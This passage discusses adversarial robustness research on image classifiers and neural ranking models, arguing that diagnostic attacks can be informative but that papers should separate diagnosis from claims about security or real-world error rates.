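A failure can be informative even if it never occurs in use. Despite their criticism, Gilmer and colleagues conclude that errors found through optimisation are still errors and worth removing if possible. *2021 attacks that matter* (2021), slides on the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, calls for attacks on real systems but values research on defences for what it teaches: "I don't care if a defense is robust." On this view, a test input, like a medical test, can be useful without resembling anything in ordinary life.

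Ben-Tov and Sharif's attacks showed that Contriever favors passages with long vectors, and tests with scrambled queries showed that BERT and T5 depend little on word order. Both findings hold regardless of how often anyone submits such inputs.

However, a diagnosis succeeds only if its finding holds beyond the test, and in image classification the findings often have not. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the small-change test for images began as a toy problem whose solution was supposed to carry over to other problems, but the best solutions were mostly optimised for the test itself. They examined the leading defence for images of handwritten digits, which had withstood many attacks using small pixel changes. It failed every time when they allowed arbitrary changes to the background but kept the digit legible. Drawing a line across the image at random also made it fail, after a median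 of six attempts.

One proposal is to hold back whole families of changes during training and test on those. For a ranking model, this could mean training on typos and word swaps and testing on paraphrases, much as Hagen and colleagues did. If the model improves only on the changes it has seen, training has suppressed only the symptom that the test exposed. If it also improves on held-back changes that include real misspellings and rewordings, the rarity of the original test queries is no longer a reason to discount the result.

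Papers do not always make their purpose clear. The forum post *unsolved research problems vs real world threat models* suggests that researchers may regard small-change attacks as a scientific puzzle but present them as a practical danger because they think acceptance depends on it. The evidence a paper needs depends on its purpose. A claim about security needs a plausible attacker, a complete system and an estimate of cost, while a claim about ordinary users needs data on how often the queries occur. A paper that only diagnoses a model's weaknesses needs none of this evidence, but it should not present its failure rate as an estimate of how often search goes wrong.
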